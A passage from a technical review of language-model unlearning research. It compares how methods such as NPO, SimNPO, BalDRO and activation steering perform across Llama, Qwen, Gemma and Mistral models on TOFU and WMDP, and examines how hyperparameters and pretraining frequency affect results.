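| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.22 / 0.56 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.75 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.34 → 0.21 | 0.34 → 0.26 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.41 / 0.51 | 0.48 → 0.29 | 0.48 → 0.41 |

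On forget01, the Llama models forgot a good deal with almost no loss of utility. The larger Gemma kept nearly all its utility but forgot too little. Both Qwen models lost about 40% of their utility, and the smaller one passed the retain-only score, a sign that it had forgotten too much.

Gradient ascent divided the models in the same way, but more sharply. The Llamas' utility stayed at 0.59 or above, and the larger Gemma again forgot little, with a score of 0.23. Utility fell to 0.00 in the smaller Qwen and 0.08 in the larger one. Someone who tested only forget01 might conclude that Qwen is fragile and the larger Gemma is resistant.

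The forget05 results undermine the conclusion about Qwen. Under SimNPO, Llama-3.2-3B lost three quarters of its utility, while the larger Qwen lost only about 15%. The smaller Qwen also kept a larger share of its utility than either of the smaller Llamas. These runs were less stable, and Turani and colleagues report that results for methods close to collapse on the Llamas varied by up to 0.15 between seeds. However, the contrast between Llama-3.2-3B and the larger Qwen is too large to be easily explained by that variation. Gradient ascent on forget05 reduced utility to 0.00 in all seven models.

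The starting scores may partly explain why the results differ between models. Before unlearning on forget01, the larger Gemma and both Qwens had forgetting scores of 0.00, compared with 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01 for the Llamas, so they had learned the invented authors at least as thoroughly as any of the Llamas. This might explain why the larger Gemma under-forgot. But the smaller Qwen had learned the authors just as thoroughly, and SimNPO removed more from it than from any other model in the table.

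### Hazardous knowledge and 4-bit rounding

Unlike TOFU, WMDP tests knowledge that models already have from pretraining, so differences in the experimenter's fine-tuning don't affect comparisons between model families. It uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 0.25.

In *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs applied NPO to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two of the models that Ly tested. They used NPO as a baseline for their own method, MANSU, which updates only a small part of the network. They also tested every model after rounding its weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory. This rounding moves each weight to one of 16 levels, so it can erase small changes made during unlearning.

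| Topic | Llama-3.1-8B: before → after NPO | Llama after rounding | Qwen3-8B: before → after NPO | Qwen after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.763 → 0.443 | 0.423 | 0.803 → 0.283 | 0.320 |
| Chemistry | 0.533 → 0.253 | 0.227 | 0.560 → 0.237 | 0.237 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.477 → 0.340 | 0.343 | 0.537 → 0.360 | 0.393 |

Qwen3-8B does not appear resistant to NPO here. On biology, NPO removed about 94% of Qwen3-8B's score above chance, compared with 62% of Llama's. On cybersecurity, it removed 62% and 60%, respectively, and on chemistry both models fell to about chance.

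The damage to other abilities also depended on the topic. After unlearning biology, Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 0.741 to 0.492, while Llama's fell only from 0.603 to 0.563. Some of Qwen's apparent forgetting of biology may therefore be a general loss of the ability to answer such questions. After unlearning cybersecurity, neither model's score fell much, with Qwen at 0.715 and Llama at 0.568.

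Rounding restored a little of Qwen's score on biology and cybersecurity but almost none of Llama's. The NPO scores are all consistent with a 300-question test, and if the test was that long, Qwen's gains of 0.037 and 0.033 amount to 11 and 10 more correct answers. The larger gain is only about 1.4 times the sampling error of a single score.

SimNPO produced a clearer contrast between the two models on cybersecurity. It brought both scores to 0.270, and after rounding Qwen's returned to 0.403 while Llama's rose only to 0.277. But SimNPO had also reduced Llama's MMLU score to 0.195, which is below chance, so Llama could no longer answer general questions and had little ability left for rounding to restore.

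A version of SimNPO designed to avoid weight changes that affect retained data gave a similar result. Qwen kept an MMLU score of 0.715, and its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered from 0.333 to 0.443. Llama's MMLU score fell to 0.297, and its cybersecurity score stayed at 0.300. Llama's forgetting may have lasted only because the model was badly damaged.

Sadhu and colleagues also tested six smaller models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. In their baseline experiments, preference-based methods such as NPO and SimNPO lowered accuracy on the forget set by an average of only 1.6 percentage points at standard settings. Accuracy fell much further in the main experiments, where the team applied the methods more aggressively, often with a large loss of general ability. This suggests that weak settings can make models from any of the three families look resistant. The average covers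 all the models, so it does not reveal whether one family resisted more than the others.

This preprint's summary does not always match its results, so it warrants some caution. For instance, the text reports recoveries of 0.06 to 0.07 under rounding for gradient-based methods on Llama and biology, but the largest in the corresponding results is 0.050.

### Where the rankings agree and reverse

Llama and Qwen are the only two families that appear in all three sets of experiments. Comparing models of similar size gives the following picture:

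| Method, task and models | Which forgot more | Which kept more of its general ability |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, forget01: Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | Unclear, but Llama came closer to its target | Probably Llama |
| NPO, biology: the same models | Qwen | Llama |
| NPO, cybersecurity: the same models | About equal | About equal |
| SimNPO, forget01: Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen 3.5 2B | About equal | Llama |
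| SimNPO, forget05: the same models | Llama | Qwen |

The evidence that Qwen loses more utility during unlearning is stronger than the evidence that it forgets less. But the utility pattern reverses on forget05, where the larger Qwen lost less utility than Llama-3.2-1B, partly because it forgot less (a forgetting score of 0.27 against 0.67). The evidence for Mistral's apparent collapse comes only from Ly's experiment, which tested one Mistral model with one set of settings.

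### What else changes with the family

Replacing a Llama with a Qwen changes the tokenizer, the question format, the pretraining data, the instruction tuning and often the size. Models in the same family can also differ in how they were made. Meta made the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and training the results to imitate larger models, so comparing them with the 8B model involves differences in training as well as size.

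Model families can differ so much in what they know before unlearning that comparing their results afterward is meaningless. Sadhu and colleagues tested recall of Harry Potter text from the MUSE benchmark, on which Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.365 before unlearning and Qwen3-8B only 0.024. Qwen scored 0.011 after NPO, but it had recalled almost none of the text to begin with.

Experimenters can reduce this problem by training the models until they all reproduce the material equally well. Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues did this in *DP2Unlearning* (2025) with Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, a smaller Microsoft model. Phi needed ten epochs to reproduce the TOFU answers almost perfectly, and Llama needed six. A fixed training schedule, like the five epochs Ly gave both Qwen3-8B and Mistral, can therefore leave one model better trained on the material than the other.

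However, Al Mahmud and colleagues also ran unlearning for five epochs on Phi but three on Llama. At the same batch size, Phi received two thirds more updates, so any difference in forgetting could come from the schedule as well as the model family. Their baselines were gradient ascent and three other methods, but not NPO, so the experiment does not directly test resistance to NPO.

The results of Al Mahmud and colleagues' own method also varied with the model. The method first trains the model on text in which an algorithm has replaced revealing phrases, then fine-tunes it on the original text without the forget set. Changing how many phrases the algorithm replaced had a marked effect on Llama's utility but little effect on Phi's. The two models differ in size as well as developer, and Al Mahmud and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to this setting.

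### Settings chosen on Llama

Much of the field develops its methods on Llama, for which models already trained on TOFU are available. Ly notes that BalDRO was tested only on Llama-2-7B. The resulting default settings may suit Llama's weights and activations better than those of other models.

Turani and colleagues' GUARD-IT method shows how large this effect can be. One number sets how hard the method pushes the model's internal activations away from the content to forget. The push is scaled to the typical size of each model's activations, which should make the number comparable across models. But they still used 0.2 to 0.3 for Llama, 0.5 for Gemma and 1.0 for Qwen, and they attribute the difference to how each developer's pretraining scales the activations.

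Qwen would have looked resistant to this method if it had been tested only at the value used for Llama. Even at 1.0, the larger Qwen reached a forgetting score of only 0.35 on forget01, compared with 0.51 for its retain-only model. Turani and colleagues think that settings beyond the range they tried could make the larger Qwen forget more.

The baselines in their study were not adjusted comparably. All used a learning rate of 1 × 10^−5, with five or ten epochs. Ly also kept her learning rate fixed for all five models. Running OpenUnlearning's usual 27 tuning trials for NPO on Qwen3-8B and Mistral, each with its own retain-only model, would show whether NPO still fails on them with suitable settings.

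## What happens when the method changes and the model stays the same

When a model resists NPO, a second experiment can help locate the cause. The experimenter keeps the model, the forget set and the retain-only reference, and changes only the learning rate or the loss. If one such change repeatably makes the model forget at acceptable utility, the earlier failure came from pairing that model with those settings, and the claim that the model cannot forget by gradient-based training is false. If a wide search finds nothing that works, a property of the model becomes the better explanation, although the search is evidence only against the methods and settings it covered.

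Sometimes a higher learning rate is enough to overcome the resistance. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested each method on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct at five learning rates, from 10^−6 to 5 × 10^−5. Its version of NPO had a retain loss that penalises any change in the model's predictions on the retain set. On Qwen3-8B, NPO with this loss needed a learning rate of 2 × 10^−5 to overcome the penalty, twice the rate that Turani and colleagues used for all their baselines.

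### BalDRO and the answers that are hardest to forget

A model does not forget every answer at the same speed. When Shao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *BalDRO*, applied NPO to one forget set, answers that the model had at first predicted about equally well soon drifted far apart. Training until the slowest answers are gone over-forgets the rest and costs utility. BalDRO tries to keep the answers in step by giving more weight to those with the highest forget loss. In the variant that Ly tested, each update has four steps:

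1. Compute the forget loss of every answer in the batch. Under NPO, a high loss means that the answer is still about as probable as it was before unlearning.
2. Divide each loss by a temperature τ and take the exponential. (Shao and colleagues call the temperature β, a letter that NPO already uses.)
3. Combine the results into one number, the log-sum-exp objective: BalDRO loss = τ × log(average of exp(loss / τ)).
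4. Add the ordinary retain loss and update the model.

The gradient of this objective is a weighted average of the answers' gradients, with weights proportional to exp(loss / τ). Suppose two answers have losses of 1.2 and 0.2. At τ = 2 the first gets 62% of the weight, and at τ = 0.5 it gets 88%. A very large τ restores the plain average, and a τ near zero puts all the weight on the answer with the highest loss. These weights give the highest average loss of any reweighting of the forget set within a fixed distance of equal weights, and training then lowers this worst-case loss.

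Shao and colleagues report that, on Llama-2-7B and forget01, this variant raised forget quality from 0.766 to 0.990 with almost no change in utility. With 40 questions, those scores correspond to gaps of 6/40 and 4/40 from the retain-only model, so the improvement amounts to two questions. The gain on forget05 was similar: forget quality rose from 0.628 to 0.965, and the gap fell from about 15 to 10 questions out of 200.

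The settings mattered more than the method. Across 16 combinations of τ and the retain weight λ, forget quality on forget01 ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, a difference of four questions. At τ = 1 and λ = 1, BalDRO did worse than plain NPO.

### BalDRO on Ly's five models

Ly added BalDRO with τ = 2 to the NPO runs on her five models and left the other settings unchanged. The gaps below are calculated from her p-values.

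| Model | Forget quality: NPO → BalDRO | Gap out of 40: NPO → BalDRO | Utility: NPO → BalDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.990 → 0.097 | 4 → 11 | 0.555 → 0.532 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.405 → 0.165 | 8 → 10 | 0.483 → 0.553 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.054 → 0.990 | 12 → 4 | 0.573 → 0.675 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.003 → 0.029 | 16 → 13 | 0.332 → 0.453 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.001 → 0.001 | 17 or 18 → 17 or 18 | 0.000 → 0.448 |

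Llama-3.1-8B went from barely passing to nearly indistinguishable from its reference, with the highest utility in the study. If that result holds up, its earlier trouble came from NPO rather than from the model. Qwen3-8B still failed, but only by one question, since a gap of 12/40 would have passed. Mistral came no closer to its reference, but it no longer lost all measured utility, as it had under NPO at the same learning rate.

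In Ly's setup, Llama-2-7B's score instead fell from 0.990 with plain NPO, which left BalDRO nothing to improve, to 0.097 with BalDRO. Shao and colleagues report 0.990 for BalDRO on the same model. Ly saw exploding gradients in her BalDRO run, so she does not count it as evidence against the method.

The formula gives reason to doubt the large changes in both directions. Before the first update, every answer has the same NPO loss, (2/β) × log 2, which is 1.39 at Ly's β of 1. BalDRO therefore weights all answers equally, and its first update is identical to NPO's on the same batch. Later, the losses stay between 0 and 1.39 as long as no answer becomes more probable than it was at the start. Within that range, at τ = 2, an answer the model has not forgotten at all can get at most twice the weight of one it has forgotten completely.

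Ly's runs had only about five updates. A difference of at most a factor of two in the last four updates seems too small to move one Llama model by eight questions and another by seven in the opposite direction. Run-to-run instability is at least as plausible an explanation, and repeated runs would settle the question. The same τ would be a much stronger intervention at β = 0.1, where the starting loss is 13.9 and the weights can differ by a factor of about 1,000.

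Ly suggests that utility improved on Qwen3-8B and Mistral because BalDRO protects the retained data more evenly, but that cannot be the direct cause, because BalDRO leaves the retain loss unchanged. For Llama-3.2-1B, she suggests that a small model may lack the capacity to absorb the extra pressure on hard answers, but her evidence is a difference of two questions.

Ly also replaced NPO on Llama-2-7B with a token-wise version, which computes a separate fading weight for each token. This version reached a forget quality of 0.766. Adding BalDRO at τ = 2 left forget quality, utility and the gibberish score the same to three decimals. Ly theorizes that the token weights already even out the differences between answers that BalDRO would otherwise balance.

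### Unlearning only the tokens that carry the fact

In "Tomas Verhalen was born in Riga", only "Riga" answers a question about his birthplace. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, try to find such tokens automatically and apply the forget loss to them. They mask the nouns in the question and measure how much the log-probability of each answer token changes. It should change a lot for "Riga" and hardly at all for "was". The score for each token weights this change at 70% and the model's uncertainty about the token at 30%. One version applies the forget loss only to the top 20% of tokens in each answer.

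Wu and Zhou tested three models on forget10. They report the logarithm of forget quality, so the best possible value is zero. If the logarithm is base 10, any value above −1.30 passes.

| Model | Utility before | NPO: log forget quality, utility | NPO on selected tokens: log forget quality, utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.529 | −2.37, 0.479 | −1.28, 0.494 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.622 | −1.49, 0.601 | −0.46, 0.609 |
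| Qwen3-8B | 0.760 | −0.75, 0.560 | −0.06, 0.581 |

Changing the loss brought all three models closer to their references and slightly raised their utility. Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B failed under plain NPO and passed under the selective version, though Phi-1.5 only barely passed. Someone who tested only plain NPO could have concluded that both models were resistant.

Qwen3-8B passed even under plain NPO and came closer to its reference than Llama-2-7B did, the reverse of Ly's result. But it lost 26% of its utility, compared with 3% for Llama-2-7B. The two studies differ in the size of the forget set and the form of the retain loss, and Wu and Zhou used the base version of Llama-2-7B, while Ly used the chat version.

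The three models had also memorized the forget set to different degrees before unlearning. Extraction strength, which measures how easily a model completes an answer from its opening words, was 0.58 for Phi-1.5, 0.81 for Llama-2-7B and 0.90 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B had memorized the answers best and still ended up closest to its reference, so strong memorization did not prevent NPO from working here.

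It is less clear that token selection caused the improvement. Ordinary NPO applies one weight to the whole answer, and that weight shrinks as the model forgets the answer. Wu and Zhou's formula gives each token its own shrinking weight, so "Riga" keeps its full gradient even after the model has forgotten the words around it. They write that equal token weights would recover the original losses, but this is true only for gradient ascent, not NPO. Their NPO comparison may therefore change both which tokens are selected and how the weights shrink.

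Gradient ascent therefore gives a cleaner test. Selecting tokens raised gradient ascent's log forget quality from −0.86 to −0.05 on Qwen3-8B and from −0.56 to −0.33 on Llama-2-7B, and utility rose by about 0.06 on both models. But dropping 80% of the tokens also changes the size of the forget gradient, as Wu and Zhou acknowledge, which changes the balance between forgetting and retention. Tuning λ separately with and without token selection would show how much of the gain remains.

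The advantage was smaller on WMDP's biology questions. Selecting tokens lowered accuracy after NPO from 34.7% to 32.8% on Llama-2-7B and from 42.6% to 40.8% on Qwen3-8B. It mainly helped preserve general knowledge, raising Qwen3-8B's MMLU score after unlearning from 57.1% to 61.6%.

### Steering Qwen3-8B without changing its weights

Qwen3-8B can also pass the TOFU test without any unlearning updates. *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights frozen and alters the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

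For each chosen layer, Nullify records the activations for prompts whose answers should stay the same and finds directions in which those activations are close to zero. It then averages the activations for the forget questions paired with their memorized answers, and again for the same questions paired with "I don't know". The difference between the two averages gives the direction from refusing to answering. Finally, it uses regression to find a matrix that maps forget questions onto this direction and retained questions to almost zero. When a user asks a question, the model multiplies the activation at the last prompt token by this matrix and shifts the activations at every prompt position towards "I don't know" by the result.

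On forget10, Nullify raised Qwen3-8B's forget quality from below 0.001 to 0.641. The word overlap between its answers and the forget answers fell from 1.000 to 0.385, close to the retain-only model's 0.434. Overall utility fell only from 0.603 to 0.574, but overlap on the retain set dropped from 0.999 to 0.801. On Llama-2-7B, Nullify reached a forget quality of 0.581 and kept a retain-set overlap of 0.95. Zhai and colleagues fitted the matrices separately for each model and steered different layers, so tuning may explain why Qwen3-8B lost more retain-set overlap.

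Nullify's success is weak evidence about NPO on Qwen3-8B. NPO changes the weights through a series of small updates. Nullify calculates its matrices directly, so it cannot be stopped by a poor learning rate, a fading gradient or a conflict with the retain gradient. Its correction also uses the last prompt token to change activations at earlier positions. Qwen3-8B normally processes text from left to right, so no setting of its weights could reproduce that calculation exactly, although some might produce similar answers.

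The retain-only model shows that suitable weights exist for Qwen3-8B, but it remains unclear whether gradient updates can reach them from the model that learned the forget set. Nullify also shows that Qwen3-8B's activations differ enough between forget questions and retained ones for a simple matrix to treat them differently. If NPO fails on this model, a complete lack of separation between the two kinds of question is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

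Nullify suppresses the content without removing it. Zhai and colleagues write that it blocks access to the answers only while the correction is active. Even with the correction active, 25% of Llama-2-7B's replies to plain questions contained a correct forget answer, compared with 8.5% for the retain-only model.

### What an audit of shared settings found

Many comparisons give every method or model the same learning rate. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (October 2026), Chew, Lu and colleagues audited this practice for models that accept images as well as text. They applied nine unlearning methods to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B to make them forget real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits.

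RMU and KL Min were compared on LLaVA-1.5-7B. KL Min is gradient ascent plus a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained data. At a learning rate of 10^−5, RMU performed better and KL Min appeared to have no effect. At 5 × 10^−5, KL Min performed much better than RMU. Testing at only one of these rates would have supported a confident conclusion about which method was better, but that conclusion would have depended on the rate chosen.

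A learning rate that is too low can make a model look resistant to unlearning. The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer "I don't know" to questions about certain fruits. Learning rates of 10^−5, 5 × 10^−5 and 10^−4 left its accuracy on one type of question essentially unchanged after eight epochs, and only 2 × 10^−4 made it forget.

Chew and colleagues then tuned the settings separately for each method and model. Four of the eight methods that use a learning rate ended up with different rates on the two models. Gradient ascent with a retain loss, for example, worked best at 5 × 10^−5 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and at 10^−5 on Qwen3-VL-8B.

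The study's own search over learning rates may have been too narrow, however. KL Min removed 45% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on image questions about the forget set but only 2.4% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. The search on LLaVA-1.5-7B went up to 5 × 10^−5, the rate that worked, but the search on Qwen3-VL-8B stopped at 2 × 10^−5. The rate chosen for Qwen3-VL-8B was the highest tried, as it was for six of the eight methods on that model. Higher rates might have worked better, so Qwen3-VL-8B's apparent resistance to KL Min could come from the limits of the search.

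NPO came last of the nine methods on both models, even after tuning. On Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions with images fell from 83% to 22% on the forget set, but also from 76% to 19% on the retain set. Chew and colleagues' description of NPO includes no retain loss, which could account for much of the drop on the retain set. They also used a single seed and trained small added matrices instead of all the weights, so the best learning rates may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

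In text-only research, *UnlearningSoup* (2026) also reports that settings tuned on one model or dataset frequently fail on others. When *Learning What to Forget* moved from a 1-billion-parameter model to Llama-3.1-8B, it retuned only the learning rate, with five trials per method, because a full search on the larger model would have taken too much compute. It kept the other settings from the smaller model, which could still favour models that resemble the smaller one.

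### How to compare two families fairly

To test whether Qwen3-8B resists NPO more than Llama-3.1-8B does, researchers would first fine-tune both models on TOFU until the models predict the forget answers equally well, with a similar average and a similar spread across answers.

Each family also needs its own retain-only model, trained on the same schedule as the model that will undergo unlearning. A second retain-only model with a different seed would be useful, because the forget quality between the two would show how high a score is realistic when neither model was trained on the forget set.

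Researchers should then give both models a search of the same size over the learning rate, β, λ and the number of updates. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) ran a separate automated search for each model and fixed the number of forward and backward passes, so that every run used about the same amount of computation. The search range has to be wide enough to include both under-forgetting and collapse. If the best setting lies at the edge of the range, as it often did in the audit, the researchers should extend the range before calling the model resistant.

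The best score from a search is also probably too high, because picking the best of many noisy scores favors lucky runs. Dorna and colleagues argue that tuning on the forget set is legitimate, because whoever removes data knows which data they want to remove. That justifies the tuning but doesn't reduce the noise. Researchers can reduce the effect of luck by choosing settings with one group of seeds and reporting results from another. Using forget10 instead of forget01 would also help. For scale, *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) ran 100 configurations of each method with five seeds each, or 500 runs per method.

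To show the whole trade-off, the researchers would plot forgetting against the share of original utility kept for every run, then compare the two families at the same loss of utility, say 5%. Comparing a single point per model can mislead. In Wu and Zhou's experiment, Qwen3-8B forgot more than Llama-2-7B under NPO but also lost far more utility. The plot should use a measure that distinguishes too little forgetting from too much, which forget quality does not.

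If the two curves coincide, the gap between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in Ly's experiment probably came from the settings, the starting fit or chance. If Qwen3-8B still does worse along the whole curve, with several seeds and with other losses such as SimNPO, that is strong evidence that a property of the model causes the gap. That property could come from the pretraining data, the instruction tuning or the architecture, and separating these requires experiments that change one at a time.

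## Knowledge seen more often in pretraining is harder to remove

Differences in pretraining data may explain why two model families respond differently to the same unlearning method. One fact may appear millions of times in a model's pretraining data and another only a few dozen times, and the proportions vary between developers. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tested whether frequency affects unlearning, first in small models trained from scratch and then in a 7-billion-parameter model with a public training corpus. In both settings, gradient-based methods removed rare facts more thoroughly than frequent ones.

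### Biographies repeated ten times as often

Krishnan and colleagues invented 10,000 people and gave each a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They turned each person's details into a six-sentence biography and six questions with answers. They then trained four GPT-2 models from scratch, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters, after dividing the people into four groups:

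- The retain group contained half the people. The models trained on both their biographies and their questions.
- The high-count group contained a sixth of the people. Their biographies appeared ten times as often as everyone else's, so they made up about two thirds of all the biographies in training.
- The low-count group, another sixth, had biographies at the ordinary rate.
- The utility group contained the rest, and served to measure damage to people whom nobody had asked the model to forget.

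The models never trained on questions about the last three groups, so they could answer such questions only by using the biographies. After 100 passes through the data, they completed nearly all the biographies correctly and scored about 80% on the unseen questions. They learned sooner about people whose biographies appeared more often, but by the end the groups' scores were close.

The team then trained the model for 20 epochs to unlearn the questions about either the high-count or the low-count group, with the retain group's questions in the retain loss. Because unlearning did not use the biographies, the team could test what remained in two ways, by asking the question and by giving the model the start of a biography to complete.

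In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent on the questions about employers reduced question accuracy to below 20% for both groups, but biography completion stayed about 20 percentage points higher for the high-count group. Someone who tested only the questions would have concluded that unlearning had worked equally well on both groups, even though much more of the high-count group's information was suppressed rather than removed. Krishnan and colleagues report similar results for the other attributes, the larger models and SimNPO.

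Unlearning also damaged the utility group, reducing its question accuracy by 25% and its biography completion by 10%. The method therefore harmed question answering more than the underlying knowledge.

The study did not test NPO itself. Neither gradient ascent nor SimNPO uses a reference model, so reference model bias cannot explain the gap. A more likely cause is that the model was more certain of the facts it saw more often. The two groups of facts could have had similar accuracy at the start despite a large difference in certainty, because a model completes a biography correctly whether it gives the right employer a probability of 0.95 or 0.9999.

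Varied wording is another possible cause. Each extra copy of a high-count biography used newly chosen sentence templates, while a low-count biography kept the same wording throughout. The completion test also used newly chosen templates, which may have favoured people the model had already seen described in several ways. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of more repetitions and more paraphrases.

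Refusal training, which teaches the model to reply "I don't know", produced no such gap in the GPT-2 models because it removed almost nothing from either group. Biography completion stayed at 98% or above for both. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models simply memorized the new reply, which had never appeared in their pretraining.

### The same experiment at four sizes

The high-count group was harder to unlearn at every model size. Under gradient ascent, larger models lost the answers to the questions but kept more of the biographies, so the gap between question answering and biography completion widened with size. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete erasure becomes harder as models grow.

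The settings also changed with model size, which weakens that conclusion. The two smaller models used a learning rate of 2 × 10^−4 and a retain weight λ of 20, while the two larger ones used 8 × 10^−5 and 25. The lower learning rate and stronger retain loss could by themselves leave more of the biographies intact. The comparison between high-count and low-count people doesn't have this problem, because both groups had the same settings within each model.

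### Counting real facts in OLMo's training data

For real facts, the team used OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, because anyone can search its pretraining corpus, Dolma. For each fact, they counted how often its two parts, such as a country and its capital, occurred within 200 tokens of each other. France and Paris did so about 18 million times, and Aruba and Oranjestad about 44,000 times.

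They built three datasets and sorted each into low, medium and high buckets by count. In each run, they unlearned either the low or the high bucket and used the medium bucket for the retain loss. ZSRE, the most varied dataset, contains questions about Wikipedia facts.

| Dataset | Median count, low bucket | Median count, high bucket | Ratio (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
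| ZSRE | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

Two tests measured forgetting. The first had the model answer paraphrased questions. The second gave it a question with the correct answer and compared the probabilities it assigned to "True" and "False" as the next word.

For the same loss of utility, scores on both tests generally dropped more for the low-count facts than for the high-count facts. For the high-count facts, the score on the paraphrased questions either dropped less or dropped while the true-or-false score stayed at 99% or above. As with the biographies, the model could stop giving an answer without losing the information.

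For capitals and ZSRE, Krishnan and colleagues report this pattern on both tests under gradient ascent, SimNPO and refusal training, so the exception for refusal training applies only to the GPT-2 models. The results for books are less consistent. Under gradient ascent, low-count books were forgotten more on the paraphrased questions, but under refusal training they were forgotten more on the true-or-false test. Books have the smallest ratio between buckets, so a weaker effect would fit the hypothesis.

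The OLMo study is closer to practice than the GPT-2 experiment but less well controlled, because famous facts differ from obscure ones in more than frequency. For example, the high bucket of ZSRE includes the continents of Libya and Mozambique, and a model could guess "Africa" even after losing any specific memory of either country. In the GPT-2 experiment, the people were invented and differed systematically only in how often their biographies were repeated.

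Counting exact phrases also misses some exposure. The low bucket for books includes the fact of who wrote "The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice", because that full title occurs near Shakespeare's name only 128 times. The play must appear far more often under its short title in OLMo's pretraining data. Such errors put well-known facts in the low bucket, which should make the measured effect of frequency too small.

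The choice of utility test also affects the results. OLMo's ability to answer questions without examples fell considerably in some runs, but its scores on small versions of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, did not. Sadhu and colleagues measured the damage to Llama and Qwen with MMLU, so they may have underestimated it.

Popularity can also change the form in which knowledge survives unlearning. *ShadowBench* describes a person without naming them and asks the model to pick another fact about the same person. After unlearning, models that reason in writing before they answer reconstructed the names of popular people in over 74% of cases. They did not reconstruct the names of little-known people, but still answered 60% to 90% of the questions about them correctly. These results suggest that rare facts may be easier to suppress but no easier to erase. However, the benchmark ranks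 popularity by Wikipedia page views, references and article length, which are only a rough guide to how often a name occurs in a training corpus.

### Pretrained facts and recently added ones

If facts from pretraining are harder to remove than newly taught ones, success on TOFU is weak evidence that a method will work on real unlearning requests. *PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of knowledge in LLaVA-1.5-13B, an image-and-text model.

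The recently added facts covered 100 invented people, 50 of whom were then unlearned. The pretrained facts covered 45 celebrities already well represented in the model's knowledge, 20 of whom were unlearned. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a penalty for moving away from the original model, and NPO.

All three methods lowered accuracy on the people to be forgotten, both invented people and celebrities. But unlearning the celebrities did far more damage to other abilities, as measured by MMBench, a general test of image understanding. The MMBench score fell by at most about 10% of its original value after unlearning the invented people, but by over 90% after unlearning the celebrities, where the model had collapsed.

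Such a large difference is hard to attribute to pretraining alone. The forget sets also differed in size, and the celebrities were a selected group. Kawakami and colleagues report using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, for the invented people, but they don't say whether they used it for the celebrities. The choice of which weights to train can greatly affect the results. In another of their comparisons, gradient ascent lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 71.1 when it updated both the language model and the layer connecting it to the image encoder, but to 48.8 when it updated only the language model.

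Chew and colleagues ran a more closely matched test with NPO. They paired real faces with invented identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and used the same unlearning settings within each pair. On LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on the invented concepts dropped sharply within the first epoch, while accuracy on the real ones fell much more slowly. The difference was smaller when they averaged over eight methods, partly because some removed little and others made the model collapse.

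Two models from different developers showed the same pattern, which suggests that the origin of the knowledge matters within each family. However, the experiment used LoRA both to add the invented facts and to remove them. Undoing a recent change to a small set of weights may be easier than changing knowledge spread across the whole network.

*Editing as Unlearning* (2025), a text-only study, provides similar evidence. It used Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B to compare ordinary unlearning with knowledge editing, which rewrites individual facts in a model. Ordinary unlearning seemed to work better on fine-tuned knowledge, and editing on pretrained knowledge. But the two kinds of knowledge came from different datasets, so the type of question could account for some of the difference.

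None of these comparisons isolates frequency, because pretrained and fine-tuned facts also differ in when and how the model learned them. Facts learned later can even be harder to unlearn. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in different orders. Both gradient ascent and NPO were slowest to unlearn the forget set when it came last.

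### A proof that forgetting pretrained facts has a cost

Chew and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why pretrained knowledge is harder to remove. Let γ be the amount by which the model's score on the unwanted content has to fall. The argument makes three assumptions about small changes to the weights:

1. Moving the weights by a distance d changes the score on the unwanted content by at most K × d. Forgetting therefore requires a move of at least γ/K.
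2. The original model is already close to its best on the knowledge to keep. To a first approximation, a move of distance d can improve that knowledge by at most ε₀ × d.
3. Every move also carries a penalty of at least (μ/2) × d² on the knowledge to keep, whatever its direction.

Putting these together gives

loss of retained knowledge ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

which is positive as long as ε₀ is less than μγ/(2K). With K = 1, μ = 0.5 and ε₀ = 0.1, for instance, a required fall of 2 costs at least 0.8, and a required fall of 4 costs at least 3.6. If frequent exposure raises the starting score, γ is larger, so the same formula would give frequent facts a higher minimum cost.

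The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is strong. It rules out any direction in which the weights could move without harming other knowledge, but a network with billions of weights may well have many such directions.

According to the proof, reverting to the model from before fine-tuning removes unwanted fine-tuned knowledge without harming other knowledge. This holds for everything the original model knew, but on TOFU, reverting would also erase the other authors, whom the model is supposed to remember. Even if a lossless solution exists, NPO may not find it.

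### What frequency can explain about model families

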